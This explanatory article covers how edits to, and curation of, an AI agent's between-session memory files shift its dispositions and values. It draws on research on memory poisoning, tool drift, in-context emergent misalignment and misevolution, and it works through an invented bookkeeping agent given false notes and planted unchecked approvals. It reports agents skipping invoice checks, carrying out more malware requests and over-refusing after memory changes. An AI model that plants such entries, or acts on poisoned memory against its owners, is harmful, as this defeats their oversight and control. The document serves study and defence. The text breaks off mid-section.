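# Changing an AI agent's values by editing its memory between sessions

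## Agents that forget between sessions and the notes they keep

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that runs it in a loop, the tools it can call (a browser, an email account, a command line) and a store of notes. Such agents answer mail, write software and keep accounts, sometimes for weeks. The language model carries nothing over from one run to the next, so it relies on the notes for information about earlier runs. Someone who edits the notes can therefore change what the agent does without changing the model. The edit might give the agent a mistaken belief or a bad habit, or it might go deeper and change the agent's values, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake and the priorities among them.

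### Why the model retains nothing

A language model is a fixed mathematical function. Training sets its weights, a very large collection of numbers usually written θ. Given a text x, the model assigns a probability p_θ(y | x) to each possible continuation y. Producing a reply doesn't change θ. Every call to the model starts from scratch, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, so the model is usually called stateless. It can draw only on what training left in the weights and on its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in at once.

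Even within one conversation, a model's memory of earlier messages comes from outside the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers to resend the whole conversation with each new message. The earlier replies in that history may not have come from Claude, because developers can write them. (A newer option, still in beta, keeps the conversation on Anthropic's side, but it expires five minutes after the last request.) Older kinds of software agent differ because they have an internal state that changes as they run. *Position* (2025), a paper against treating language-model agents as ordinary agents, concludes that a model will not recall commitments or preferences from earlier exchanges unless somebody puts them back into its context.

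A session is one continuous run of the agent, during which the program keeps adding to the context. A reset erases that context, and only what the program has saved in the memory store survives. The memory store is text or code kept outside the model, which the program reads back into the context in later sessions. Each item in the store is called an entry.

### The loop

With a store attached, the agent goes round the same cycle again and again:

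1. The agent acts on a task.
2. Feedback arrives, such as an error message, a test result or a correction from the user.
3. A model, often the same one, writes an entry about what happened.
4. The session ends and the context is gone.
5. A new session begins, and the program retrieves entries and places them in the context.
6. The agent acts again, with those entries in view.

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the last two steps in symbols in *From Storage to Experience*. At time t the agent observes o_t and retrieves m_t = Retrieve(M, o_t), where M is the whole store. It then draws its action a_t from the distribution π_θ(a_t | I, o_t, m_t). Here I is the agent's fixed instructions, and π_θ is its policy, the rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions, with weights θ that stay frozen throughout.

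The formula has two places where somebody can intervene without changing θ. The first is M itself, where any insertion, deletion or rewriting of entries counts as an edit, whoever makes it. The second is curation, which means choosing which entries to keep, summarise or retrieve. Curation can change m_t even if every entry is true.

### Two systems from 2023

The loop's current form comes from research on agents that learn from their own attempts. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work among three models. An Actor generates text and actions, and an Evaluator scores the attempt, sometimes only as pass or fail. A Self-Reflection model then reads the attempt, the score and the existing memory, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead. The system adds this lesson to a buffer, usually limited to one to three lessons so that it fits in the context,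 and the Actor tries again.

One test used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer. The agent had to detect its own failures. In the simpler version, a hand-written rule triggered reflection when the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times or took more than thirty actions. This version completed 130 of 134 tasks over twelve rounds. The same agent without written lessons stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds, and one common failure was acting as though it held an object it had never picked up. In a separate question-answering test, the agent scored 8 percentage points higher with written lessons than when it was simply shown its last attempt.

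Shinn and colleagues describe the agent's policy as its memory combined with a choice of model weights, and only the memory changed in their experiments. They acknowledge that the method depends on the model's ability to judge its own work and isn't guaranteed to succeed. The experiments were also limited because the agent was retrying tasks it had just failed, so a lesson only had to apply to a situation the agent had already met.

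Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, built a second system that aimed at transfer to new situations. It is an agent for the video game Minecraft that stores programs. GPT-4 proposes each next task from the agent's inventory, its surroundings and its record of successes and failures. These tasks all serve one aim that the researchers wrote into the prompt, to discover as many diverse things as possible. GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, runs it in the game, reads the errors and revises it, for up to four rounds. A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the task is done, and only programs that pass go into the skill library.

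The system turns a description of each program into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When a new task comes up, it embeds a rough plan for the task along with the current state of the game and retrieves the five nearest skills. The researchers then emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and set four unfamiliar tasks. With its library, the agent solved every task in all three runs, in about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 and failed one run. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, a different agent that had solved none of the four tasks by itself, and it then solved three of them at least once. Three runs per task is a small sample, but the AutoGPT result shows that an entry can shape the behavior of an agent that had no part in the experience it came from.

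### What agents store now

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own devices, keeps its memory as text files in a folder. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the system saves to disk. That page and OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* describe the following layout.

| File or folder | Contents | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions | Start of a session |
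| SOUL.md | Persona, boundaries, tone | Start of a session |
| IDENTITY.md | Name, manner, emoji | Start of a session |
| USER.md | The owner's profile and preferences, phrased as directives | Start of a session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Start of a session |
| memory/ (one file per day) | Running notes and observations | The last two days' notes after a reset, older ones through search |
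| skills/ | Instructions and scripts for particular tasks | When a task calls for them |

SOUL.md is a self-description file, which records who the agent is and what it cares about. OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md template* tells the agent, "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files _are_ your memory." It invites the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is, and asks it to tell the user when it does. OpenClaw's default *AGENTS.md* asks the agent to write down decisions, lessons and mistakes, because "mental notes" do not survive a restart.

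Some writing happens without any request from the owner. Before the program condenses a long conversation to save space, it runs a silent turn that prompts the agent to record what matters. A scheduled background process called dreaming, on by default, scores recent notes and promotes the best into MEMORY.md. The score depends partly on how often the agent has recalled a note and for how many different queries. Dreaming is curation in the sense above. As a safeguard, it does not promote material from sources that the system has marked as untrusted.

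Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks and let twenty researchers probe them. They note that an agent can modify all of these files itself, including its own operating instructions. They also found continuity across sessions fairly unreliable in the version they used. When a researcher asked an agent named Ash whether it remembered their conversation of the night before, Ash answered that it wakes up fresh each session and retains only what is in its memory files. The researcher then pasted in a genuine transcript of the conversation. Ash had no memory to check it against, but immediately apologised for the mistakes in it.

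Coding agents also keep notes between sessions. According to Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, Claude Code, the program starts every conversation by loading instructions the user has written and notes the agent has written for itself. The manual cautions that the model treats these texts as context and that nothing enforces them. The same caution applies to memory stores in general, since an entry is one of several influences on the agent's choice.

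Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and resources. The company published the format as an open standard in December 2025, so a skill written for one product can be used in another. According to the standard's site, Agent Skills, an agent loads a skill in three stages. At startup, it sees only the skill's name and a short description. It normally reads the full instructions only if a task matches the description, so the description affects whether the skill is used at all. The agent then follows the instructions, running any bundled scripts it needs.

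### Kinds of entry

Researchers have classified such material in several ways. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) uses terms from psychology, dividing it into episodic memory of past experience, semantic memory of facts about the world and the agent itself, and procedural memory of how to do things. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates these categories with a customer-support agent that needs a record of what happened with a customer, the returns policy, and a script for processing the return. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) separates factual memory from experiential memory, which it divides into cases, strategies and skills. Questions about values need a slightly finer division, into five kinds.

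- A **fact** is a statement about the world, the user or a past event. The prompts in *Mem-T* (2026), a system that trains agents to manage memory, ask for concrete, verifiable statements of what happened.
- A **lesson** is a rule or warning drawn from experience, like the reflections in Reflexion.
- A **worked example** is the record of a particular case, kept as a pattern for later ones.
- A **skill** is a procedure in words or code.
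- A **self-description** tells the agent who it is, what it cares about or how it behaves.

Lessons involve the most interpretation, since someone or something has to decide what to conclude from an experience. In *Memory as Belief* (2026), the memory-writing prompt settles much of this in advance. It supplies several attempts at the same question, each labelled a success or a failure, and asks for transferable rules. It tells the model to trust the successful attempts where they conflict with the failed ones, and to write only a warning or a check if every attempt failed. Because the labels count as authoritative, a wrong label could turn a mistake into standing advice.

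*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sorts OpenClaw's files into three categories. The skills folder is capability (what the agent can do), MEMORY.md is knowledge (what it knows), and SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md are identity (who it is and how it behaves). These categories are convenient for locating things, but they are a poor guide to what a given sentence does once the model reads it. Under the default instructions, some lessons go into AGENTS.md, an identity file, while MEMORY.md can hold standing decisions alongside plain facts. Someone can also type a remark about what matters into the knowledge file, or a factual claim into the file about the agent's character.

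### Editing the store and retraining the weights

Retraining and editing memory both change how an agent acts. Retraining adjusts the weights, θ. It requires access to the weights, training data and computing power, and it affects every agent that uses the new weights, in every session, whatever its notes contain. Nobody can read the new weights as a list of changes. Editing memory alters the stored notes, M, and leaves θ unchanged. Anyone who can write to the files, including the agent, can make an edit. It affects only agents that read those notes, and only in sessions where the edited entry reaches the context. A person can usually read the edit, but its effect still depends on weights that the reader cannot inspect in the same way.

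*EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can improve while its underlying model stays frozen. The system examines a coding agent's failures, has one model propose a new or revised skill and another build the skill folder, and keeps the result only if it scores well enough on separate questions. Each version of the agent differs from its parent only in its skill folders and some accompanying text and records, so any lasting difference in performance must come from these. Accuracy on a set of hard web-search questions rose from 26.6% to 38.7%. One of the new skills required the agent to keep searching and compare several sources before settling on an answer, a habit that an experimenter could instead have tried to train into the weights.

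### The bookkeeping agent

Suppose a wholesale firm runs a bookkeeping agent for one session each working day. For every invoice, the agent opens the matching purchase order, compares quantities and prices, and approves payment only if they agree. It has done this for months. Its memory store holds the firm's procedures, some notes on suppliers and records of past invoices.

Suppose three copies of this agent have the same weights and the same store, and someone makes one edit to each copy between Monday's session and Tuesday's.

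- The first copy receives a false note. It states that an audit found errors in the suppliers' invoices to be extremely rare. There was no audit, and errors are fairly common.
- The second copy receives a statement that missed errors matter little here. It makes no claim about how often errors occur.
- The third copy receives twenty records of approved invoices that were never checked. They have the same format as the genuine records, and each runs straight from the invoice to the approval. None of them gives a reason.

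The edits reach the model by different routes. The note and the statement are single sentences, and in a layout like OpenClaw's they could sit in a file that the program loads every morning. The twenty records would more likely arrive through search. A new invoice resembles old ones, so a system that retrieves the five most similar entries, as the Minecraft agent did, could easily retrieve only unchecked approvals.

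If each edit works, all three copies will approve the day's invoices on Tuesday without opening any purchase orders, and someone who sees only the list of payments will not be able to tell which copy received which edit. Experiments would be needed to show how strongly real models respond to each kind of entry.

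## How stored entries change what an agent tends to do

The owner of the bookkeeping agent needs to know how it will treat future invoices, including some from new suppliers. That depends on the agent's disposition, which is how it tends to act across a range of situations, including ones that have not occurred.

### Why one changed action is weak evidence

Given an observation o, the agent draws its action a from the distribution π_θ(a | I, o, Retrieve(M, o)). More exactly, its disposition is the full set of these probabilities for every o in the range of interest. An edit that turns the store M into M′ changes the disposition if it shifts those probabilities over much of the range, which can happen while θ and I stay the same.

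Suppose an agent skips the purchase order check for 2 invoices in 100 before its memory is edited. If it skips one after the edit, the edit may not be the cause. Running the agent fifty times on the same invoice would show whether the edit changed how it handles that invoice, but not whether it changed how it handles others. An entry that names one supplier, for example, might change only how the agent treats that supplier. A good experiment therefore repeats each trial, compares the edited agent with a copy that received a harmless entry of the same kind, and includes situations that the entry doesn't mention.

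A stored entry can also change an agent's behavior in ways that a test misses. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar problem with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start behaving badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. Mixing harmless examples into the training, or adding harmless training afterwards, can make the model look normal on ordinary test questions, but the bad behavior returns when questions contain cues from the original training. In a memory store, an entry that search retrieves only for certain suppliers has no effect on a test that uses other suppliers.

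Storing an entry does not by itself change what an agent tends to do. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests separately whether an agent can recall a stored preference and whether it acts on that same preference. In one example, the agent remembers that the user has a pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing. Most evaluations of memory systems test only recall, so a good score is little evidence of how an agent will act.

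### Repeating similar cases

A stored record most directly affects tasks that closely resemble the one it describes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that record each task and what they did, then retrieve the most similar records as examples for each new task. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records (2,392 tasks, with four examples retrieved for each), another predicts a car's path (2,000 tasks, one example each), and the third identifies attacks on networked devices (1,200 tasks, three examples each). Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

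The more similar a new task was to the retrieved tasks, the more similar the agent's output was to the retrieved outputs. The researchers call this pattern experience-following, and they also found it with two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

The correlation alone doesn't prove much. Similar tasks tend to have similar right answers, so the outputs would look alike even if the agent ignored its records. A comparison on the driving agent is more convincing, because the researchers kept the retrieved cases the same and replaced only the agent's stored paths with correct ones. Performance differed immediately, so the content of the stored answers must have been affecting the new ones. In another test, they added noise to the driving agent's initial records, and performance fell sharply within 500 tasks even though the agent added no new records.

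They also compared four rules for what to store. All runs began with the same small set of records. The scores below are the percentage of tasks each agent got right. For the driving agent, a path counted as right if it stayed close enough to the correct one.

| What the agent adds to its store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
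| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

With its weights unchanged, the health-records agent was about three times as accurate when it stored only checked attempts as when it stored everything. Experience-following helps explain the gap. A mistaken output goes into the store, the program retrieves it for a similar task, and the agent copies the mistake, which adds another bad record. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. It matters most for agents that gather their own experience, but a planted record could spread the same way.

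The effect varied widely. The network agent's score hardly changed under any rule. Some records closely resembled the new task but led to outputs quite unlike the stored ones. In the revised version of the paper, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that even records that look correct can be unhelpful or misleading as examples. Because the new tasks were of the same general type as the stored ones, the results are good evidence about cases similar to a stored one. They suggest that planted approvals would influence the bookkeeping agent most on invoices that resemble the planted ones.

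### How the number of examples matters

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers an equation for questions like how many planted records it would take to change an agent's behavior. It treats a language model as assigning weight to two patterns of behavior, a target pattern c (such as answering like a narcissist) and its complement c′, which is everything else. The paper calls the weight on c a "belief", but it is closer to the model's estimate of which character or rule it should be following than to an ordinary belief about the world.

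Let p be the probability that the model acts according to c. The odds are p/(1 − p), and the equation gives their natural logarithm:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- **N** is the number of examples of the target behavior in the context.
- **b** is the log odds before any examples. It is strongly negative for behavior that training has suppressed.
- **γ** (gamma) sets how much weight the examples carry.
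- **α** (alpha) sets how quickly additional examples lose force. At α = 0, every example would count equally.
- **m** is the strength of direct steering, in which an experimenter adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.
- **a** is the change in log odds for each unit of steering.

The equation's form comes from Bayes' rule, where the odds after seeing evidence equal the odds before it times a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence under c divided by its probability under c′. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the starting odds contribute b and the examples contribute a separate term. If every example fits c and counts equally against c′, that term grows in proportion to N. Earlier measurements had shown that later examples add less, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply the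 term by a discount of N^(−α), which makes it proportional to N^(1−α). Steering adds a·m to the log odds regardless of the text. Someone who can only edit the agent's files has no access to its activations, so in that case m = 0.

The log odds convert back to a probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)). The crossover N* is the number of examples at which the two patterns are equally likely. There p = 1/2, the odds are 1 and the log odds are 0, so

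a·m + b + γ(N*)^(1−α) = 0

(N*)^(1−α) = −(a·m + b)/γ

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This makes sense only if a·m + b is negative, because otherwise the target behavior already has at least a 50% chance without any examples.

With the invented values m = 0, b = −6, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.4, the crossover is (6/0.9)^(1/0.6), or about 23.6 examples.

| Examples in context (N) | Log odds | Probability of the target behavior |
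|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.00 | 0.2% |
| 6 | −3.36 | 3% |
| 12 | −2.00 | 12% |
| 24 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 48 | 3.18 | 96% |

Someone watching only the behavior would see little change at first and then a rapid one. The first six examples raise the log odds by 2.64 and the probability by about 3 percentage points. Going from 12 to 24 examples raises the log odds by less, 2.06, but the probability by about 40 points. A small change in the log odds changes the probability p by roughly p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is about 0.01 when p is 1% and 0.25 at the crossover, where p is 50%, so the same evidence changes the probability about 25 times as much near the crossover. The rapid change in behavior therefore doesn't require an abrupt change inside the model. A test at 6 examples could easily have found no problem, although the log odds had already moved nearly halfway to the crossover.

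The crossover depends on the starting log odds as well as on the examples. If steering contributed a·m = 2 in the same invented case, the crossover would fall to about 12 examples. Anything else that raised the starting log odds by 2 would have the same effect in the equation.

To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and five sets of 1,000 questions. Each question asked the model whether it would say a given statement. The target characters were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Half the in-character answers were yes and half were no, so always saying yes would match the character only half the time. The context held up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered in character.

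The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α on some steering strengths and predicted behavior at others. Predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across the five sets. Predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.97, which is perhaps more impressive, because a flexible S-shaped curve will match most S-shaped data fairly well. The equation also worked for a task with no character in it, where the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news.

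The equation fits averages over many contexts better than individual responses. The experiments covered only choices between a pattern and its complement, and all the examples favored the same pattern, whereas a real memory store would contain a mixture. The models were also small, and answering yes or no about a statement is very different from running a company's accounts.

N counts only the examples in the model's context, which may be fewer than those in the store. With the invented values above, twenty planted approvals would give the bookkeeping agent a 36% chance of skipping the purchase order if all twenty reached the context. If the program retrieved only five of them, the chance would be under 3%. The retrieval settings could therefore matter more than the number of planted records.

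### Notes about the user that affect unrelated work

A stored entry can affect tasks unrelated to its subject. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents notes about a user's private tastes and then asked them to use professional tools. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalog with a tool that offers quick or comprehensive validation. The user's reading habits are no reason to choose quick validation. The researchers call it memory-induced tool drift when such irrelevant notes shift an agent towards worse settings.

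The study used 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five traits and seven professional fields. The traits were impatience, thrift, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk, and self-reliance. The fields included healthcare, finance and law. Each scenario came with five or six notes that reflected the trait and a set of neutral notes with the same structure, length and level of detail. This design separates the effect of the trait from the effect of having notes at all.

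Every agent ran each scenario five times without notes, five times with neutral notes and five times with biased notes. The degradation rate is the share of critical settings that moved from their no-notes value to a worse one, as determined by a fixed rule. Across eight models from several companies, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral notes and from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased notes. The difference between the two conditions ranged from 0.33 to 0.78, depending on the model.

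These figures come from what Dabas and colleagues describe as a worst-case stress test, so they do not estimate how often tool drift happens in practice. One language model wrote each scenario, another (GPT-5.2) attempted it, and the first then revised it over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible. People checked whether the most successful attempt was realistic and whether the notes were irrelevant. The scenarios also caused drift in other models, most of which drifted more than GPT-5.2, the model that the process had targeted.

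The model that wrote the notes could see the task, so the notes might have worked through shared vocabulary. For example, a note about a "quick" read could have prompted the word "quick" in a setting. To test this, Dabas and colleagues reshuffled the notes so that each task got a set that reflected the same trait but came from a different scenario and shared no key terms with the task. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 85% of the original effect remained, as excess degradation fell from 0.742 to 0.632. With GPT-5.4, only 41% remained, as it fell from 0.430 to 0.177. Shared wording therefore explains part of the effect, and more of it for GPT-5.4, but a good part remains without it.

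The reshuffled test is the study's best evidence that the agents' disposition changed, because they applied the trait to tasks other than the ones the notes were written for. Some selection remains, because the tasks still came from the set that the process had tuned to produce drift.

The researchers also varied the share of biased notes and found that even a small share could bring the drift close to its maximum. In the invented example above, the effect built up gradually, and a handful of examples made little difference. The log-odds equation could fit the test result with a large γ or a starting point near the crossover, but models may instead obey stated preferences and imitate worked examples.

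The researchers looked for signs of this inside Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations are open to inspection. They ran the model with explicit instructions to act on a trait in every decision, then with instructions to do the opposite, and recorded the activations just before it filled in a critical setting. The difference between the two averages gave a direction for each trait. They then removed the instructions, supplied the notes and measured how far the notes moved the activations along that direction. Biased notes moved the activations further than neutral notes did for all five traits.

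In 66 scenarios where biased notes had led to a worse setting, the researchers also pushed the activations the opposite way, and the model returned to the correct setting in 49. One objection is that activations just before an answer mostly reflect what the answer will be, so anything that leads to a bad setting would move them in the same direction. The researchers partly addressed this by calculating the direction for each scenario from other scenarios with the same trait but different tasks. The overlap makes it plausible that the notes worked somewhat like instructions, at least in this one model.

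Programs that manage memory can make the problem worse. Dabas and colleagues repeated the test with three widely used memory frameworks, which decide what to store from a conversation and what to retrieve, and the drift persisted. The frameworks often dropped the personal context and kept the preference as a general directive, so the agent never saw the information showing that the preference was irrelevant. A framework can therefore turn a true remark about someone's leisure into standing advice about work just by choosing what to keep.

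Instructing GPT-5.4 in the system prompt to classify each note's relevance and ignore irrelevant ones reduced its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still well above the neutral rate of 0.07. A separate filter removed every biased note from the original scenarios, but on 50 harder cases that required some reasoning to judge relevance, it kept only 61% of the relevant notes and let through about 10% of the irrelevant ones.

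These notes all described the user's tastes, not the agent. An assistant that misapplies a note about its user's love of bargains now tends to act differently, but it may still be trying to please the user, so its goals may not have changed.

### From narrow examples to general conduct

Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow examples of bad behavior lead a model to behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025) that examples in the context could also produce it, with no change to the weights. They explain it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

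Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, point out that such prompts show the model harmful answers and also lay them out as a series of questions and responses with the last response left blank, which encourages the model to continue in the same manner. To separate the effect of the content from that of the layout, they took sets of eight harmful answers giving reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. They presented each set in two versions, once as the assistant's own responses to earlier questions and once as extracts from documents to consult.

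The model then answered 64 other questions. Another language model judged the answers, counting a response as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more misaligned answers when it saw the reckless responses as its own, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. When it saw them as documents, the rate stayed below 1%. People who didn't know which version they were reading found a similar gap. The gap also held on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. For instance, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off social support if it had seen the responses as its own, but gave sensible advice about learning the language and meeting people if it had seen them as documents.

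Further tests showed that the question-and-answer layout wasn't essential. When Liu and colleagues told the model to continue the style and attitude of the harmful financial documents, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68%. The same instruction had no such effect with safe documents of the same length.

For some models, it mattered where the harmful answers appeared. Gemini followed the cue about equally whether they appeared as its own earlier messages or as tool output. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers in 35% of cases for finance and 19% for sports when the harmful answers appeared as its own messages, but in less than 2% when they appeared as tool output. This matters for memory stores because agents often find older notes by searching, and search results usually arrive as tool output.

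Other models showed no gap, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Even in Gemini, the effect for finance was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts, as the model refused more often. Perhaps a long run of harmful answers makes the danger easier for the model to recognise. The log-odds equation cannot represent this decline, because its probability can only rise as matching examples accumulate. So the smooth curve that fitted a small model's answers about its personality doesn't hold for stored examples in general.

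In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned models on 822 varied prompts and measured how far each prompt lay from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data. On this evidence, a model can misbehave well outside its training examples without having changed equally everywhere. Harmfulness showed no such decline with distance when a prompt simply told the model to adopt an evil character. Stored examples might follow either pattern, and the fine-tuning results alone don't establish which.

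Harmless material can also cause broad shifts. Fine-tuning on a few innocent facts about an unnamed historical figure can lead a model to answer unrelated questions as that person. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that examples in the context can produce similar shifts, but that this failed with three other datasets from the original fine-tuning research, which covered German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names.

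Liu and colleagues came closest to testing a working memory store in an experiment with retrieval. They mixed equal numbers of harmful and safe documents and had a program fetch eight for each question. When the prompt presented these documents as evidence, 1.0% of answers to on-topic finance questions and 2.6% of answers to on-topic sports questions were unsafe. When it presented them as behavior to continue, the rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. The effect spread much less to unrelated questions. On the full set of questions, the finance material produced misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, which was not statistically different from zero after correction.

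The surrounding instructions could also cancel the effect. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues put harmful answers and a demand to continue them into the user's message, which produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. Adding a system message that marked this material as untrusted evidence reduced the rate to zero in all four conditions, each with 105 answers. They did not test attacks designed to get around the system message, but the result suggests that whether stored records are harmful could depend on how an agent's program introduces them.

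## When the agent's own experience is selected and distilled

Researchers wrote many of the entries in the experiments above, but most of a working agent's memory comes from its own experience. The agent's dispositions can change even if every entry is true, because a person or program selects which records to keep, shortens them and labels some as successes.

Some selection is unavoidable. *Hippo* (2026), which proposes a way to manage agent memory, reports that agents that kept adding experiences without consolidating them lost their early gains and eventually did worse than with no memory. Many systems therefore distil their records. *Marginal Advantage Accumulation for Memory-Driven Agent Self-Evolution* (2026) describes this as compressing a set of task records {τ₁, …, τ_N} into a reusable memory {m₁, …, m_K}.

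Curation counts as an edit when it deletes or rewrites records. Over many sessions, small acts of curation can add up to drift, a change in the agent's dispositions or values that nobody chose as a whole.

### How true records can mislead

The bookkeeping agent can illustrate four ways for this to happen. The numbers are invented.

**What the program keeps.** Suppose the agent has handled 100 invoices. It paid 60 after checking them and held back 40 because something didn't match. The program stores every payment, since those tasks are finished, but only one in ten of the held invoices. The odds of finding a payment in the store are the odds in the agent's real experience times the ratio of the two retention rates:

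odds in store = (60/40) × (1/0.1) = 15

Of the 64 stored records, 60 (94%) are payments. If the program drew five of them at random, the chance that all five were payments would be about 72%, compared with about 7% if it drew from the full set of records.

The agent opened the purchase order before each of those 60 payments. A program that shortens records to save space could drop this step because it was the same every time. The shortened records would then show the approval directly after the invoice, like the twenty planted records in the third copy of the agent.

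**How cases become rules.** The agent once paid three invoices from one supplier without a purchase order, because the owner had confirmed them by phone. A summary might read, "This supplier's invoices do not need a purchase order," which leaves out the owner's confirmation. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar illustration, in which repeated summarising turns a user's mild preference into a strong one.

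**What counts as success.** Suppose suppliers rate how the agent handles their invoices, and the program labels highly rated cases as successes. Checking an invoice delays payment, so suppliers give poor ratings when the agent checks carefully. Each label accurately reflects a rating, but a model that consults the stored cases for advice will find that checking tends to fail. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) included biased feedback among its test conditions and found that biased memory updates made agents substantially less safe.

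### Learning from ordinary work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harmful changes of this kind. They call it misevolution when an agent's attempts to improve itself have unintended and undesirable results. In one experiment, they ran SE-Agent, a program that distils strategies from past attempts, on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model. The agent spent three rounds on 50 ordinary software problems. They then gave the model its accumulated memory along with 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware.

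The model refused 99.4% of these requests without the memory and 54.4% with it. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6% of requests. The remaining responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks, for instance because the code was incomplete. Over the same three rounds, the agent went from solving 46% of the 50 software problems to solving 60%, so an owner who judged the memory by the work it was meant to improve would have kept it.

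The experiment doesn't establish which part of the memory caused the change. The original prompt was a single sentence describing the model as a helpful coding assistant. The later prompt was much longer and included an invitation to learn from "previous successful" tasks. Shao and colleagues did not test the same invitation with neutral material, or a prompt of the same length without the memory.

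Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, supply part of the missing control. They let agents gather experience from harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful requests with the three most relevant entries from that experience in the context. The agents carried out more harmful requests with their experience than without it in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models and three safety tests. On a test of harmful browser tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

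In a second version, the agents kept updating their memory as they worked. The researchers also ran a control that replaced the retrieved experience with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on the browser test was 37% at first, 51% with experience and 38% with the extra instructions. Results for the other models were similar, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the effect. A stricter control would have used neutral experiences in the same format, as Dabas and colleagues did with their notes about users.

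Zhao and colleagues also read cases where experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the stored steps had given the agent a way to proceed. Some steps were general routines, such as opening something and placing an object inside, while others were harmless in their original setting but dangerous in the new one, such as lighting a flame in a house. But in 18% to 39% of cases in the household test, depending on the model, the main cause was that the memory had corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a task it had previously failed for technical reasons. These cases show that the agent became more competent, but they are little evidence that it became more willing to do harm.

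In the closest thing to a controlled test of curation, the researchers next added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience and stored records of only the completed tasks, only the refusals, or both. When memory kept only the completed tasks, GPT-4o carried out more and more harmful requests as its memory grew. Keeping refusals, with or without the completed tasks, largely prevented the rise. It also reduced the agent's success on harmless tasks, which suggests that it had started refusing too much. A program that stores only finished work would discard those refusals, much as the bookkeeping program discarded most of the held invoices.

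### When good ratings count as success

Shao and colleagues also tested what happens when past ratings conflict with what the user needs. They prepared 40 cases, divided among sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a new request and six past interactions, three successful and three failed. The prompts listed how often each available action had succeeded. In the customer service prompt, an interaction counted as a success if the customer's satisfaction score was 90 or higher.

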